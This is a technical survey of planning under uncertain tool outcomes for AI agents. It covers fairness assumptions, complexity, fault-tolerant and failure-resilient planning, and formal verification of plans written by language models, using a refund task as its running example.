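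A planner can make different assumptions about different tools. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) introduces *dual FOND planning*, in which the modeller labels each action as fair or unfair. Strong cyclic planning is the special case in which all actions are fair, and strong planning is the case in which none are. In the paper's test problem, an agent on a grid makes moves with uncertain but fair results while an adversary moves as it likes, and the solution is neither strong nor strong cyclic. For a tool-using agent, the modeller could treat brief network errors as fair and the answers of an untrusted service as unfair.

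### How hard is it to find a plan?

Both backward computations take time polynomial in the number of states, but a problem described by *v* yes-or-no variables has 2ᵛ states, so every extra variable doubles the number. Rintanen considers whether a plan exists that never loses the possibility of reaching the goal, and measures the difficulty of this question against the length of the compact description, which is what a planner receives.

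| What the agent can observe | Each action has one outcome | Actions may have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

The entries are complexity classes, and each problem is *complete* for its class, meaning it is as hard as any other problem in the class. PSPACE problems can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the description. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, EXP exponential time, and 2-EXP doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ᵛ. The left-hand column assumes that the agent may start in any of several states. When actions have several outcomes, the complexity is the same whether or not the plan may contain loops, so strong planning is no easier in the worst case than strong cyclic planning.

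An ambiguous tool error is a case of partial observability. Rintanen handles partial observability by planning over *belief states*, which are sets of states that the agent can't yet tell apart. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states, but the number of sets of those states has 309 digits.

In the original refund task, an error might hide a successful payment, so it changes the agent's belief from {*n* = 0} to {*n* = 0, *n* = 1}. A ledger lookup that always works and is always up to date would split this belief into {*n* = 0} and {*n* = 1}. The agent could then retry if *n* = 0 and stop if *n* = 1, which is a strong cyclic plan over beliefs. The plan fails if a refund can stay pending indefinitely, because the agent can then never be sure that the ledger is up to date.

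These results concern plans that succeed with certainty or with probability 1. For a lower target, such as 99%, the problem remains EXP-complete under full observability. When the agent can't observe the whole state, it becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can always determine whether a plan with at least that chance of success exists. This is because the exact probabilities then matter, and there are infinitely many probability distributions over states to consider, rather than finitely many sets of states.

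All of this describes the worst case for *finding* a plan. Checking an existing plan can take much less computation, because the checker only has to examine the states that the plan can reach.

### Doing the best one can

When no strong plan exists and there is no good reason to assume fairness, the agent can still look for a *best-effort* plan, which is one that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it reaches the goal in every environment where the other does, and in at least one more. An *environment* here is a rule that fixes the outcome of every call after every possible history.

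When errors are clean, refunding once and then stopping is not a best-effort plan, because retrying succeeds in every environment where the single refund does and also in those where only a later attempt works. Best-effort plans always exist, and if a strong plan exists, the best-effort plans are exactly the strong ones.

There is a simple way to build one. The backward computation gives the set *T* of states from which the agent can force success. A similar computation, which requires only one outcome of an action to be good instead of all of them, gives the larger set *W* of states from which success is possible. The agent follows a strong plan in *T* and a weak plan in the rest of *W*. Elsewhere it may do anything, since the goal cannot be reached.

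Best effort is a fairly weak standard. Suppose the network may deliver a card refund twice, while a failed bank transfer has no effect. Repeating the bank transfer until it succeeds would be a strong cyclic plan and would never overpay. But a best-effort plan can still try the card first, because in some environments the card works at once and the bank transfer never does. The definition depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a double payment. If avoiding double payments matters more than avoiding missed ones, the designer has to add a separate safety requirement.

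*FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) presents a solver that finds both strong and best-effort plans. In the usual way of writing these problems, goals and preconditions list only facts that must be true, so additional true facts never make a goal harder to reach. For example, if the agent can force a refund whenever it has the customer's bank details, it can also do so when it has the details and the card is open. The solver therefore saves memory by storing only the minimal states of *T* and *W*, from which it can recover the rest.

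A plan can be represented as a list of instructions, each with a set of facts, an action and a rank. In any state, the agent takes the action of the lowest-ranked instruction whose facts all hold. In a strong plan, every possible outcome of that action satisfies the facts of a lower-ranked instruction, so the rank is an upper limit on the number of steps left. The list also serves as a certificate, because one can check this limit one instruction at a time.

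Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin tested FONDANT on standard puzzles, such as ones about lifts, doors and flat tyres, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. For strong planning, they compared it with two leading planners, PR2 and FOND-SAT.

| Solver | Strong plans found, out of 213 |
|---|---|
| FONDANT | 213 |
| PR2 | 204 |
| FOND-SAT | 162 |

FONDANT's slowest solution took 12.2 seconds, and PR2 was faster on most of the easy problems. FONDANT also proved that nine further problems have no strong plan, taking less than four seconds on each, while neither of the other planners gave a full proof. For best-effort planning, FONDANT answered 46 of 47 problems, against 34 for the earlier solver BeSyftP. Of those 46, 36 had a strong plan, eight had only a weak plan and two had neither.

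To get 213 solvable problems, the researchers had to remove some outcomes from two of the puzzle families. They deleted the outcomes in which an action has no effect from the air-travel family, and the outcome in which changing a tyre fails from the tyre family. With those outcomes included, none of the 15 air-travel problems and only three of the 15 tyre problems had a strong plan. The deleted outcomes are like the clean errors in the refund task, so we can infer little from the solver's perfect score about how many strong plans would exist for agents whose tools can always fail once more.

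### Safety doesn't need fairness

The outlook is better for guarantees that nothing bad will happen. A state is *safe* if the agent has a conditional plan that avoids every failure state from then on, whatever the outcomes. In the refund task, the failure state is *n* = 2. If two refunds to the same customer are already pending and the agent can't cancel either, the state is unsafe even though *n* is still 0.

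To find the unsafe states, one can again work backwards from the failure states, repeatedly adding any state in which every available action has at least one outcome already in the set. This is the strong-plan computation with the roles reversed, as if an opponent picked the outcomes to cause a failure. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) observes that this opponent doesn't violate fairness, because it aims to cause a failure in finitely many steps and so gains nothing by staying in a cycle. Fairness restricts only infinite runs, and any finite run that ends in a failure could continue fairly. Dropping the assumption therefore adds no new ways to violate safety. For example, the retry plan with clean errors never pays twice, even if the tool fails forever and the payment is never made.

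Schmalz and Jain's work supports a method for testing learned agents, such as neural networks trained to control a vehicle. When a simulated run ends in failure, the tester wants to know which decision was at fault. No choice made in an unsafe state could have guaranteed a good ending, so the mistake was an action the agent took in a safe state that could lead to an unsafe one.

The tester has to decide whether many individual states are safe, so it needs a fast method. Working backwards from the failure states takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, but it ran out of memory on Schmalz and Jain's test problems because there were so many failure states. An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches forward from the state in question and often needs to look at only a few others. Schmalz and Jain prove that TarjanSafe can still take exponential time in the number of states,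 because it may explore a state again along every path to it.

A new algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate plan and follows it until it reaches a state known to be unsafe. It then marks as unsafe any state where every action can lead to an unsafe state, switches to other actions where it can, and repeats until it has a safe plan or has shown that none exists. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states, and its best case matches TarjanSafe's. The two were about equally fast on most test problems, and iPI settled nearly all of these within a second. The exception was a version of Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to keep avoiding obstacles indefinitely. There, iPI's advantage in confirming that states were safe grew exponentially with problem size, while the two performed about the same on unsafe states.

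## Can a plan be guaranteed to survive a fixed number of faults?

When the refund tools can fail any number of times, no strong plan exists. But if they fail at most *k* times in one run, and an error still means that no money moved, the agent only has to be willing to try the refund *k* + 1 times. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant introduced *fault-tolerant plans*, which reach the goal in every run with at most *k* faults, in *Synthesis of Fault Tolerant Plans for Non-Deterministic Domains* (2003), and developed the idea in *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2004). They observed that actions usually work in practice, but hardly any are certain to. A plan that covers every combination of failures therefore often doesn't exist, while a plan that covers one or two failures may still be very likely to succeed. They compare this to a two-engined aircraft, which can survive the loss of one engine but perhaps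 not of both.

### Adding a fault counter

In this model, every action has one *primary effect*, which is what it does when it works. It may also have several *secondary effects*, which are the ways it can fail. The planner enforces the fault budget by adding a counter *f* to the state, so that (*s*, *f*) means "the world is in state *s* and *f* faults have occurred so far". The actions then follow two rules:

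- A primary effect changes *s* and leaves *f* alone.
- A secondary effect changes *s* and raises *f* by one, and it is possible only while *f* < *k*.

A goal state counts as reached whatever the value of *f*. A fault-tolerant plan is a strong plan for this enlarged problem, so the backward computation for strong plans finds one whenever one exists, and the plan it finds minimizes the worst-case number of steps. The table shows the computation for the refund task with clean errors and *k* = 2, with states written as (*n*, *f*).

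| Round | State added | Why a refund works from here |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) | The customer already has the money |
| 1 | (0, 2) | The budget is spent, so the refund succeeds |
| 2 | (0, 1) | It succeeds, or leads to (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | It succeeds, or leads to (0, 1) |

The initial state enters in round 3, so three calls are enough. The counter multiplies the number of states by *k* + 1, which is a modest increase when *k* is small.

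With *k* = 0, a fault-tolerant plan is just a valid plan. Jensen and colleagues place the plans for larger *k* between weak plans and strong cyclic ones, but a strong cyclic plan isn't always fault-tolerant. *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2016) gives an example in which block A sits on block B, the goal is to have A on the table, and a robot's gripper sometimes drops what it picks up. One strong cyclic plan repeatedly picks A up and puts it back on B until the gripper drops it on the table. This plan eventually reaches the goal if outcomes are fair, but it can't reach the goal if the gripper never fails, so it isn't fault-tolerant even for *k* = 0.

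### A main plan and a recovery plan

An ordinary planner can find a valid plan, list the states that a single failure could lead to, and look for a route to the goal from each of them. Jensen and colleagues point out that this is enough to check a given plan but not to find a plan that will pass. If some failure state has no route to the goal, the planner has to change the main plan and start checking again, possibly many times.

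For *k* = 1, the 1-FTP algorithm builds a main plan to use before any fault and a recovery plan to use after one. The recovery plan doesn't have to handle further faults, because the guarantee covers only one.

1. Start both plans from the goal states.
2. Find states with an action whose primary effect leads into the main plan and whose secondary effects all lead into the recovery plan. Add them to the main plan.
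3. If there are none, extend the recovery plan backwards by one step, using primary effects only, and try again.
4. Stop when the main plan covers the initial state. If the recovery plan can't grow and step 2 still finds nothing, no plan exists.

This keeps the recovery plan small but sometimes makes the route longer. In one small example, the algorithm returned a plan that took four steps in the worst case, when three would have been enough. But in most of the experiments, the algorithm was faster than the strong-plan computation on the enlarged problem, often about twice as fast.

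A guided version, 1-GFTP, uses a distance estimate to steer the main plan towards the initial state, then discards any unneeded parts of the recovery plan. This helps when a failed action leads to a state far from the one a successful action would have reached. In an artificial grid world, a failed move swapped the agent's two coordinates, moving it across the board. Guiding the ordinary strong-plan computation worked only on the three smallest boards, while board size barely affected 1-GFTP.

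The most realistic test was a model of a steel plant in Ghent. Vehicles carrying molten steel sometimes failed to move, but could try again later. The four treatment machines that had a substitute could break down permanently, and the fifth could not fail. With two loads of steel to cast, only 1-GFTP, of the four algorithms tested, performed well within the limit of 500 seconds (on a 500 MHz processor).

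Whether a plan can be guaranteed to survive faults depends partly on whether the system has backups. A model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft originally had four kinds of error, but the researchers could keep only two because the spacecraft's electrical system lacked backups for the others. Similarly, if the refund agent has only one payment tool and that tool can break permanently, no plan can survive the breakdown.

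### When is fault tolerance easy to plan for?

Domshlak's *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2013) shows that the problem's difficulty depends on how many outcomes each action has when nothing goes wrong. If some actions have two or more fault-free outcomes, the problem is as hard as strong planning in general, even for a small fault budget. If every action has exactly one, as Jensen and colleagues assumed, the problem is in PSPACE, so in the worst case it is no harder than planning without faults. If the fault budget *k* is also constant and the plan's runs are polynomially long, the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

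In the easier case, the calls that fail and the ways they fail determine the whole run. Suppose a plan makes at most 20 calls, each of which can fail in one way. With no limit on faults, it could have up to 2²⁰ runs, or about a million. With at most two faults, it has at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. A checker can go through these by following the run without faults and, at each call, also following the branch where that call fails, with one fewer fault allowed. It only has to remember its current position and one unfinished position for each fault on the current branch.

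Lookups don't fit this case because they can have more than one fault-free outcome. For example, a ledger lookup may correctly return "refunded" or "not refunded". Domshlak mentions actions that acquire knowledge as a reason to study the harder problem, and tool-using agents perform many such actions.

A budget also changes what a good plan does before anything goes wrong. In Domshlak's example, a robot drives across a small map where some roads can puncture a tyre, and spare tyres lie at two places near the start. With *k* = 0, the robot drives straight to its destination. With *k* = 1, it picks up the spare on its way. With *k* = 2, it detours to collect the other spare before taking the dangerous roads. An agent that waited for a puncture before replanning might have no spare within reach. In the refund task, asking for the customer's bank details before trying the card would be a similar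 precaution.

### Turning the problem into ordinary planning

Ordinary planners are fast and well developed, but they produce linear plans, and a fault-tolerant plan branches at every call that may fail. Domshlak's solution is a compilation, which translates the problem so that an ordinary planner writes out the branches one after another. The simplest case is when each action can fail in only one way.

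The translated problem contains *k* + 1 copies of the state. Copy *i* holds the current state of an unfinished run with *i* faults. When the planner applies an action in copy *i*, it updates that copy with the primary effect and writes the state that a failure would produce into copy *i* + 1. The planner must finish the unfinished run with the most faults before it returns to one with fewer. One copy per fault count is enough because any earlier run in copy *i* + 1 has reached the goal by the time an action writes a new failure state there.

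For the refund task with clean errors and *k* = 1, the planner could return these steps:

1. Refund in copy 0. Copy 0 now has *n* = 1, and copy 1 opens with *n* = 0.
2. Refund in copy 1. The budget is spent, so copy 1 also has *n* = 1.
3. Close copy 1, which has reached the goal.
4. Close copy 0.

Read back as a conditional plan, this is "refund, and if it fails, refund again".

If actions can fail in several ways, one call may leave several unfinished runs with the same number of faults, and each run needs its own copy of every state variable and action. If each action has at most *b* outcomes, including the intended one, the translation needs *k*(*b* − 1) + 1 copies to tolerate *k* faults. For example, tolerating two faults when each action can fail in three ways requires seven copies. Domshlak therefore assumes a constant bound on the outcomes per action, so that for a given *k* the number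 of copies doesn't grow with the problem.

Domshlak tested the translation on 30 grid versions of the tyre problem, 29 of which had no strong plan. The table shows how many tasks each method settled within ten minutes, either by finding a plan or proving that none exists.

| Fault budget | Planner for branching plans | Translation and ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 8 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
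| *k* = 2 | 5 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| *k* = 4 | 3 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The two methods used different planning programs, so some of the difference may come from the programs and not the translation.

For tool-using agents, limiting each tool's faults separately may be more natural than limiting the total. Domshlak notes that this version is also in PSPACE, but the NP result and the translation don't carry over to it.

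### When the budget runs out

A plan designed to tolerate *k* faults guarantees nothing after fault *k* + 1. After fault *k*, it can also include calls whose failure would be disastrous, because the planning model assumes that no more tools will fail.

In one of Domshlak's abstract examples, the agent can start with a safe step that may fail without changing anything, or with a shortcut that either reaches the goal at once or ends in a dead end. If at most one fault can occur (*k* = 1), a correct plan tries the safe step and, if that fails, takes the shortcut, which can "no longer" fail. Domshlak proves that when every action has at least one fault-free outcome, the agent never needs to base its choice of action on how many faults have occurred. Whatever works in a state when more faults may still occur also works there when fewer may. In the example, the agent can repeat the safe step until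 it succeeds, which gives a strong cyclic plan that never risks the dead end.

This doesn't remove the problem in states that the plan reaches only after the budget is used up. A designer can handle those states by treating safety and goal achievement separately. The planner first rules out every action that could lead to an unsafe state under any number of faults, then applies the budget only to reaching the goal. If fault *k* + 1 occurs, the customer may go unpaid but won't be paid twice.

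Camacho and McIlraith point out that someone has to know, compute or guess *k* in advance. As an alternative, they define plans that reach the goal as long as the number of faults is finite, and so work for every *k*. One such plan is to retry a refund that fails cleanly until it succeeds. But like a plan that relies on fairness, it sets no limit on the number of calls.

Another approach is to accept that the budget may run out and plan again when it does. Pineda, Lu and colleagues studied this in *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty* (2013) with known fault probabilities, where the aim is good expected performance rather than a guarantee. They found that including every possible error slowed probabilistic planners badly because it greatly increased the number of reachable states. Planning for at most *k* faults and continuing to plan during the run gave near-optimal performance in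 two test domains, even when more than *k* faults occurred.

*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a later version in which the planner uses the full probabilities until *k* faults have occurred. After that, the planner ignores further faults and scales up the probabilities of the normal outcomes to sum to one. It judges a choice of *k* by the expected cost of the whole task, including the cost of replanning.

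Replanning also assumes that the agent can safely pause to make a new plan. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, point out that an unplanned outcome may leave the agent in a state where pausing is unsafe. They propose using a more detailed model in some states than in others, so that the agent is less likely to reach a risky state without a plan.

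The designer can also prepare a lesser goal for when the assumptions fail. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) ranks several models of the same world from optimistic to cautious and gives each its own goal. In its example, a robot first aims to reach its destination undamaged. If it gets scratched on the way, it aims only to arrive, and if a step fails altogether, it returns to base for repair. Running would be quicker than walking, but under the most cautious model it could break the robot and make every goal impossible, so the robot walks from the start. The refund agent could begin with "refund exactly once" and fall back to "never refund twice, and tell a person". This works only if none of its earlier calls risks a double payment.

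### Tools that stay broken

Repeating a call makes sense only if the fault may be temporary. Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, assume instead that a failed action changes nothing in the world and that the agent can never use it again. Their examples are a blocked road and a petrol station that turns out to be closed.

Under this assumption, a state is *K-resilient* if the agent can still reach the goal from it after up to *K* failures. The definition is recursive. Every goal state is *K*-resilient for all *K*, and any other state is 0-resilient if some valid plan leads from it to the goal. For *K* ≥ 1, a state *s* that isn't a goal is *K*-resilient if it has an action *a* such that

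- the state after *a* succeeds is *K*-resilient, and
- *s* is (*K* − 1)-resilient when *a* is no longer available.

Suppose the refund agent has the customer's bank details and errors are clean. The state *n* = 0 is then 1-resilient, because the agent can reach the goal with a card refund or, if that fails, a bank transfer. It isn't 2-resilient, because if both tools fail, the agent has nothing left to try. If failures were temporary, three attempts at the card refund alone would survive two failures.

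In general, surviving *k* lasting failures at one step takes *k* + 1 different ways to do that step, while surviving *k* passing failures takes only *k* + 1 attempts. A *K*-resilient plan also works when failures are passing, since it never relies on an action that has failed. A plan made for passing failures may not survive lasting ones, so an agent that can't tell which kind it faces should plan for lasting failures if it has enough tools. The fault counter can handle both kinds in one model if the state records which machines are broken, as in the steel plant.

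In these planning problems, a failure removes only one action, such as driving from one particular town to another, and leaves every other drive available. If tools were modelled the same way, a refund of $40 and two refunds of $20 would count as different actions, though an outage at the card company would block all of them. To get a guarantee against outages, the modeller has to make one failure disable every call to the tool.

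### Checking resilience with an ordinary planner

Aineto and colleagues present an algorithm, RESPLAN, that follows the definition and uses an ordinary planner to find routes.

1. Find a valid plan from the initial state to the goal.
2. Go back along it from the end. At each state, suppose that the next action fails, remove it, and check whether the state is resilient to the remaining *K* − 1 failures. This check may itself require new plans and further removals.
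3. If a state fails the check, record it as not resilient and look for a plan that avoids it.
4. Stop when the initial state has passed, or when no plan is left to try.

The paper's example uses a map with seven towns and *K* = 2. The planner first proposes driving from A to B, then taking the train through F to the goal G. The train is the only way out of F, so a single failure there would strand the agent, and RESPLAN rules F out. The next proposal goes through D, where the agent can continue to G by car, by train, or by driving to F and taking the train from there. D passes the robustness check, followed by B and A, and the algorithm returns the route A–B–D–G.

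RESPLAN also avoids repeating failed checks. If a state isn't resilient to *k* failures when some actions are unavailable, restoring *m* of those actions can't make it resilient to *k* + *m* failures, because the *m* extra failures could disable exactly the restored actions.

The algorithm returns a linear plan, although the agent may not follow it to the end. It proves that a route to the goal remains after each failure, up to the limit, and the agent can find that route by replanning when it needs to. The guarantee depends on the agent continuing through states that are still resilient enough. A replanner that just takes the shortest remaining route could enter a state like F and lose the guarantee.

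The researchers tested RESPLAN on 136 tasks, with a limit of half an hour for each combination of task and budget. They compared it with MyND and FOND-SAT, two planners for actions with several possible outcomes, after translating the tasks into a form those planners could use.

| Failures allowed | Plans found by RESPLAN | By MyND | By FOND-SAT | RESPLAN proved none exists | MyND proved none exists |
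|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| *K* = 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| *K* = 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| *K* = 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 15 |

RESPLAN found many more plans, while MyND was better at showing that no plan exists. A short paper by Rovetta (2025), also called *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, describes ongoing work to recognise impossible cases earlier by finding an upper limit on how many failures a state could survive.

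The totals combine two sets of tasks with very different results. The researchers created 30 of the tasks themselves, with enough spare vehicles and equipment to make high resilience possible. RESPLAN found plans for 29 of these at *K* = 2 and for nine at *K* = 4. The other 106 tasks came from standard planning competitions, in domains chosen because they had some redundancy. RESPLAN found plans for 56 of these at *K* = 1, twelve at *K* = 2, and none at *K* = 3 or *K* = 4. Many of the cases where it found no plan remain undecided, so we can't say how often one existed.

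### Errors that hide what happened

All these planners assume full observability, and Jensen and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe faults. The ambiguous errors in the original refund problem violate this assumption. We can extend the fault counter to cover them, but the planners above cannot handle that extension.

Suppose that at most *k* faults can occur and that a refund call can return an error whether or not the money moved. Suppose also that success messages are always true and no refund stays pending. After an error, the agent can check the ledger any number of times. Readings can be false, but each false one counts as a fault. The error is also a fault, so at most *k* − 1 readings can be false. Most of 2*k* − 1 readings must therefore be true, so the majority shows whether the money moved. This takes one reading for *k* = 1 and three for *k* = 2.

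Fewer readings are not always enough. With 2*k* − 2 readings, half might be "paid" and half "not paid". Whichever is true, *k* − 1 readings are false, and the error brings the total to *k* faults. That is the number allowed, so the agent can't rule out either answer.

But it can often stop early, because *k* matching readings can't all be false. We can see this for *k* = 2 by tracking the pairs (*n*, *f*) that remain possible after an error.

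| What the agent has seen | Pairs still possible |
|---|---|
| An error | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Then "paid" | (0, 2), (1, 1) |
| Then "paid" again | (1, 1) |

If the customer hadn't been paid, the last reading would have been a third fault, so the agent can discard that possibility. This is planning over belief states with a fault counter inside each state.

The agent now has a strong plan for refunding exactly once. After an error, it reads the ledger until the answer is certain, stops if the customer has the money, and otherwise tries again. With *k* = 1, this takes at most three calls, which are a refund, a reading and another refund. With *k* = 2, it takes at most six. The longest run is a refund that returns an error, two true readings, a second refund that returns an error, one more reading and a final refund.

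If success messages can also be false, the agent has to check them. It has not yet seen a definite fault, so up to *k* pieces of its evidence may be false, and it needs 2*k* + 1 pieces to guarantee that most are true. The success message counts as one, so the agent needs 2*k* ledger readings.

The vote works only if the budget limits the number of false readings. A ledger that is an hour out of date may give the same wrong answer a hundred times. If the fault model counts this as one fault, because it has one cause, no number of readings is enough. The agent would need a source that can't fail for the same reason, such as the bank's own record. A compromised ledger tool would cause the same problem.

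### What does a budget of *k* buy?

A guarantee for up to *k* faults becomes a probability once we know how likely more than *k* faults are. Suppose that a plan makes at most *N* calls, including those needed for recovery, and that each call has a fault with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of exceeding the budget is then at most

1 − Σ C(*N*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

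where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *N* calls have faults. The table gives the result for 20 calls with a 5% chance of a fault in each.

| Fault budget | Chance of more faults than the budget |
|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | 64.2% |
| *k* = 1 | 26.4% |
| *k* = 2 | 7.5% |
| *k* = 3 | 1.6% |
| *k* = 4 | 0.3% |

A plan that is merely valid thus has only a 35.8% chance of meeting no faults. A plan that tolerates two faults reaches its goal with probability at least 92.5%, and guaranteeing 99% takes a budget of four. The true success rates may be higher, since a plan can survive more faults than it is certified to tolerate. More reliable tools have a similar effect to a larger budget. If the fault rate falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of exceeding a budget of *k* = 1 falls from 26.4% to 1.7%.

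Short plans need smaller budgets. If each call in the refund task has a 5% chance of a fault of the kinds allowed above, a single attempt succeeds 95% of the time. The three-call plan for *k* = 1 refunds exactly once with probability at least 99.3%, and the six-call plan for *k* = 2 does so with probability at least 99.8%. These figures include the chance that the ledger readings are false.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that faults are independent. Suppose instead that 5% of runs take place during an outage in which every call fails, and that there are no faults otherwise. Each call still has a 5% chance of a fault, but a run of 20 calls now exceeds the budget 5% of the time whether *k* is one or ten. That is less often than in the independent case for *k* = 1, but about three times as often for *k* = 3. Allowing more retries doesn't help during such an outage, so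 the plan needs a tool that the outage doesn't affect.

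## Can a plan written by a language model be verified before it runs?

The planners in the last two sections compute their plans from a formal model, so the plans are correct for that model. A language model writes its plan as text, which does not guarantee that each call's precondition will hold. A separate program can still check the plan and certify it before the agent acts.

### How often do plans break the rules?

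*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) measured how much such a check would catch. Four language models were given 50 tasks in plain English, such as delivering packages by truck and plane or assigning patients to hospital beds. Each task had a hidden formal model in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, which determined whether each action was allowed and whether the plan reached the goal. Ten of the tasks had no solution. Each language model tried every task with each of six prompting methods and three agent designs, for a total of 1,800 runs.

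When the models wrote a complete plan at the start, between 46% and 64% of their plans for solvable tasks, depending on the prompting method, contained an action whose precondition did not hold. These plans made up 89% of all failures. The best combination, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks.

The models did worse when they acted one step at a time and a forbidden action ended the run. The best success rate in this setting was 40%, even though an agent could have written the whole plan before acting. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Having the same model review each action before it was executed didn't help. With the review, 66% of runs on solvable tasks still ended in a forbidden action, compared with 67% without it. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that generates unsafe plans can also generate justifications for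 them when it critiques its own work. The models also identified an impossible task in only 32 of 360 runs.

All four were older models that don't deliberate at length, and newer ones plan much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 difficult tasks written directly in PDDL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. However, a language model's plan isn't guaranteed to be valid, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator and discarded those that failed.

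Both groups already had a formal model to check plans against. A customer-service agent usually has only tool descriptions and a policy document in English, so someone has to write a formal model from them.

### Translating the plan for a model checker

A language model can do the translation. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o and GPT-5 to turn plans in English into *Kripke structures* in four steps. A Kripke structure is a set of states, each labelled with the facts that hold in it, together with one or more initial states and the allowed transitions between states.

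1. Each fact about the world becomes a yes-or-no variable.
2. The starting situation gives the variables their initial values.
3. Each action becomes a conditional update, which applies the action's effects if its preconditions hold.
4. An extra variable records the current stage of the plan, so that the actions happen in order.

The language model also writes the goal in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes whole runs. In LTL, F *p* means that *p* holds at some point in the run, and G *p* means that it holds at every point. For the refund task, "refund at least once" is F(*n* ≥ 1) and "never refund twice" is G(*n* ≤ 1). A program called a model checker then searches the structure for a run that violates the formula, which would be a counterexample to the plan.

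Ramani and colleagues tested this on plans from a simplified version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark. The task was to say whether each plan was valid. They also asked the language models to judge the same plans directly. In the table, "no verdict" means the model checker could not process the translation, and the accuracy figures exclude those cases.

| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy on the rest |
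|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

If we count the missing verdicts as failures, GPT-5's accuracy with the model checker falls to 89.3%, which is lower than its accuracy without the formal step. The model checker gives correct results for whatever structure it receives, so the extra errors must come from translating the plan into that structure. In some cases, GPT-5's structure passed the check but didn't fully match the original plan, so the resulting proof was about a different plan.

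The encoding may also allow some invalid plans to pass verification. If an action's preconditions fail, the conditional update apparently leaves the variables unchanged. Suppose a plan first attempts a bank transfer without the customer's bank details, then refunds the card. The transfer does nothing, the card refund brings *n* to 1, and the formula F(*n* ≥ 1) holds, although the first call was not allowed. To catch this, the specification needs a second formula requiring the preconditions of every call to hold when the plan makes that call.

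Dantas and colleagues also note that model checking becomes intractable as plans get longer and involve more facts.

### Writing the plan in a formal language

The language model can also write the plan in a formal language. A theorem prover can then check the plan directly, without a translation that might change its meaning.

Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, did this with Lean, a programming language and theorem prover. They asked GPT-5.6-Sol for programs that solve every problem of a given kind. In one kind, a worker walks a one-way path from a shed to a gate and has to tighten loose nuts there with single-use spanners. The solution is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. GPT-5.6-Sol then had to prove that, for every problem satisfying stated constraints, each action is allowed when its turn comes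 and the final state meets the goal.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it. Stein and colleagues obtained programs with valid proofs for 12 of the 13 kinds of problem they tried, though people still had to supply the constraints. These proofs establish validity for any number of problems, but they do not cover faults because every action had exactly one outcome.

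### How SOTERIA checks a plan

He and colleagues use the same approach in SOTERIA, where plans can branch on what the tools return and must follow a company's policy. A language model first drafts the tool contracts and policy rules from the documentation. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add missing rules. This took a few hours for each benchmark, and the finished contracts and rules can be reused for every task in the same domain.

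For each request, the language model writes a plan as a *guarded transition system*, a graph whose nodes are stages of the plan and whose edges are tool calls. An edge can have a *guard*, a condition that the data collected so far must meet before the agent can make the call.

The verifier then works out a *symbolic state* for each stage, which is a formula describing all the values the plan's variables could have at that point. Suppose the symbolic state is Σ, and the plan takes an edge with guard *g* and calls a tool with postcondition *Q*. The next symbolic state is then

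Σ′ = Σ ∧ *g* ∧ *Q*.

If several edges lead to the same stage, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". One formula can therefore cover every result the contracts allow, even when there are infinitely many. The verifier uses these formulas for three checks.

- **Tool contracts.** Every call must meet its precondition *P*, so Σ ∧ *g* must imply *P*.
- **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. At each stage before the end, some values must satisfy Σ, since otherwise the plan can never reach that stage. If the stage has guards, Σ must also imply that at least one of them is true.
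- **Policy rules.** On every path to an end of the plan, the calls made along the way must satisfy every rule.

To check the policy rules, the verifier logs each call's position, inputs and result, and tracks which tool results each variable depends on. A rule can then require, for example, that a refund amount comes from the reservation rather than being generated by the language model. Dafny, an automated program verifier, attempts the proofs.

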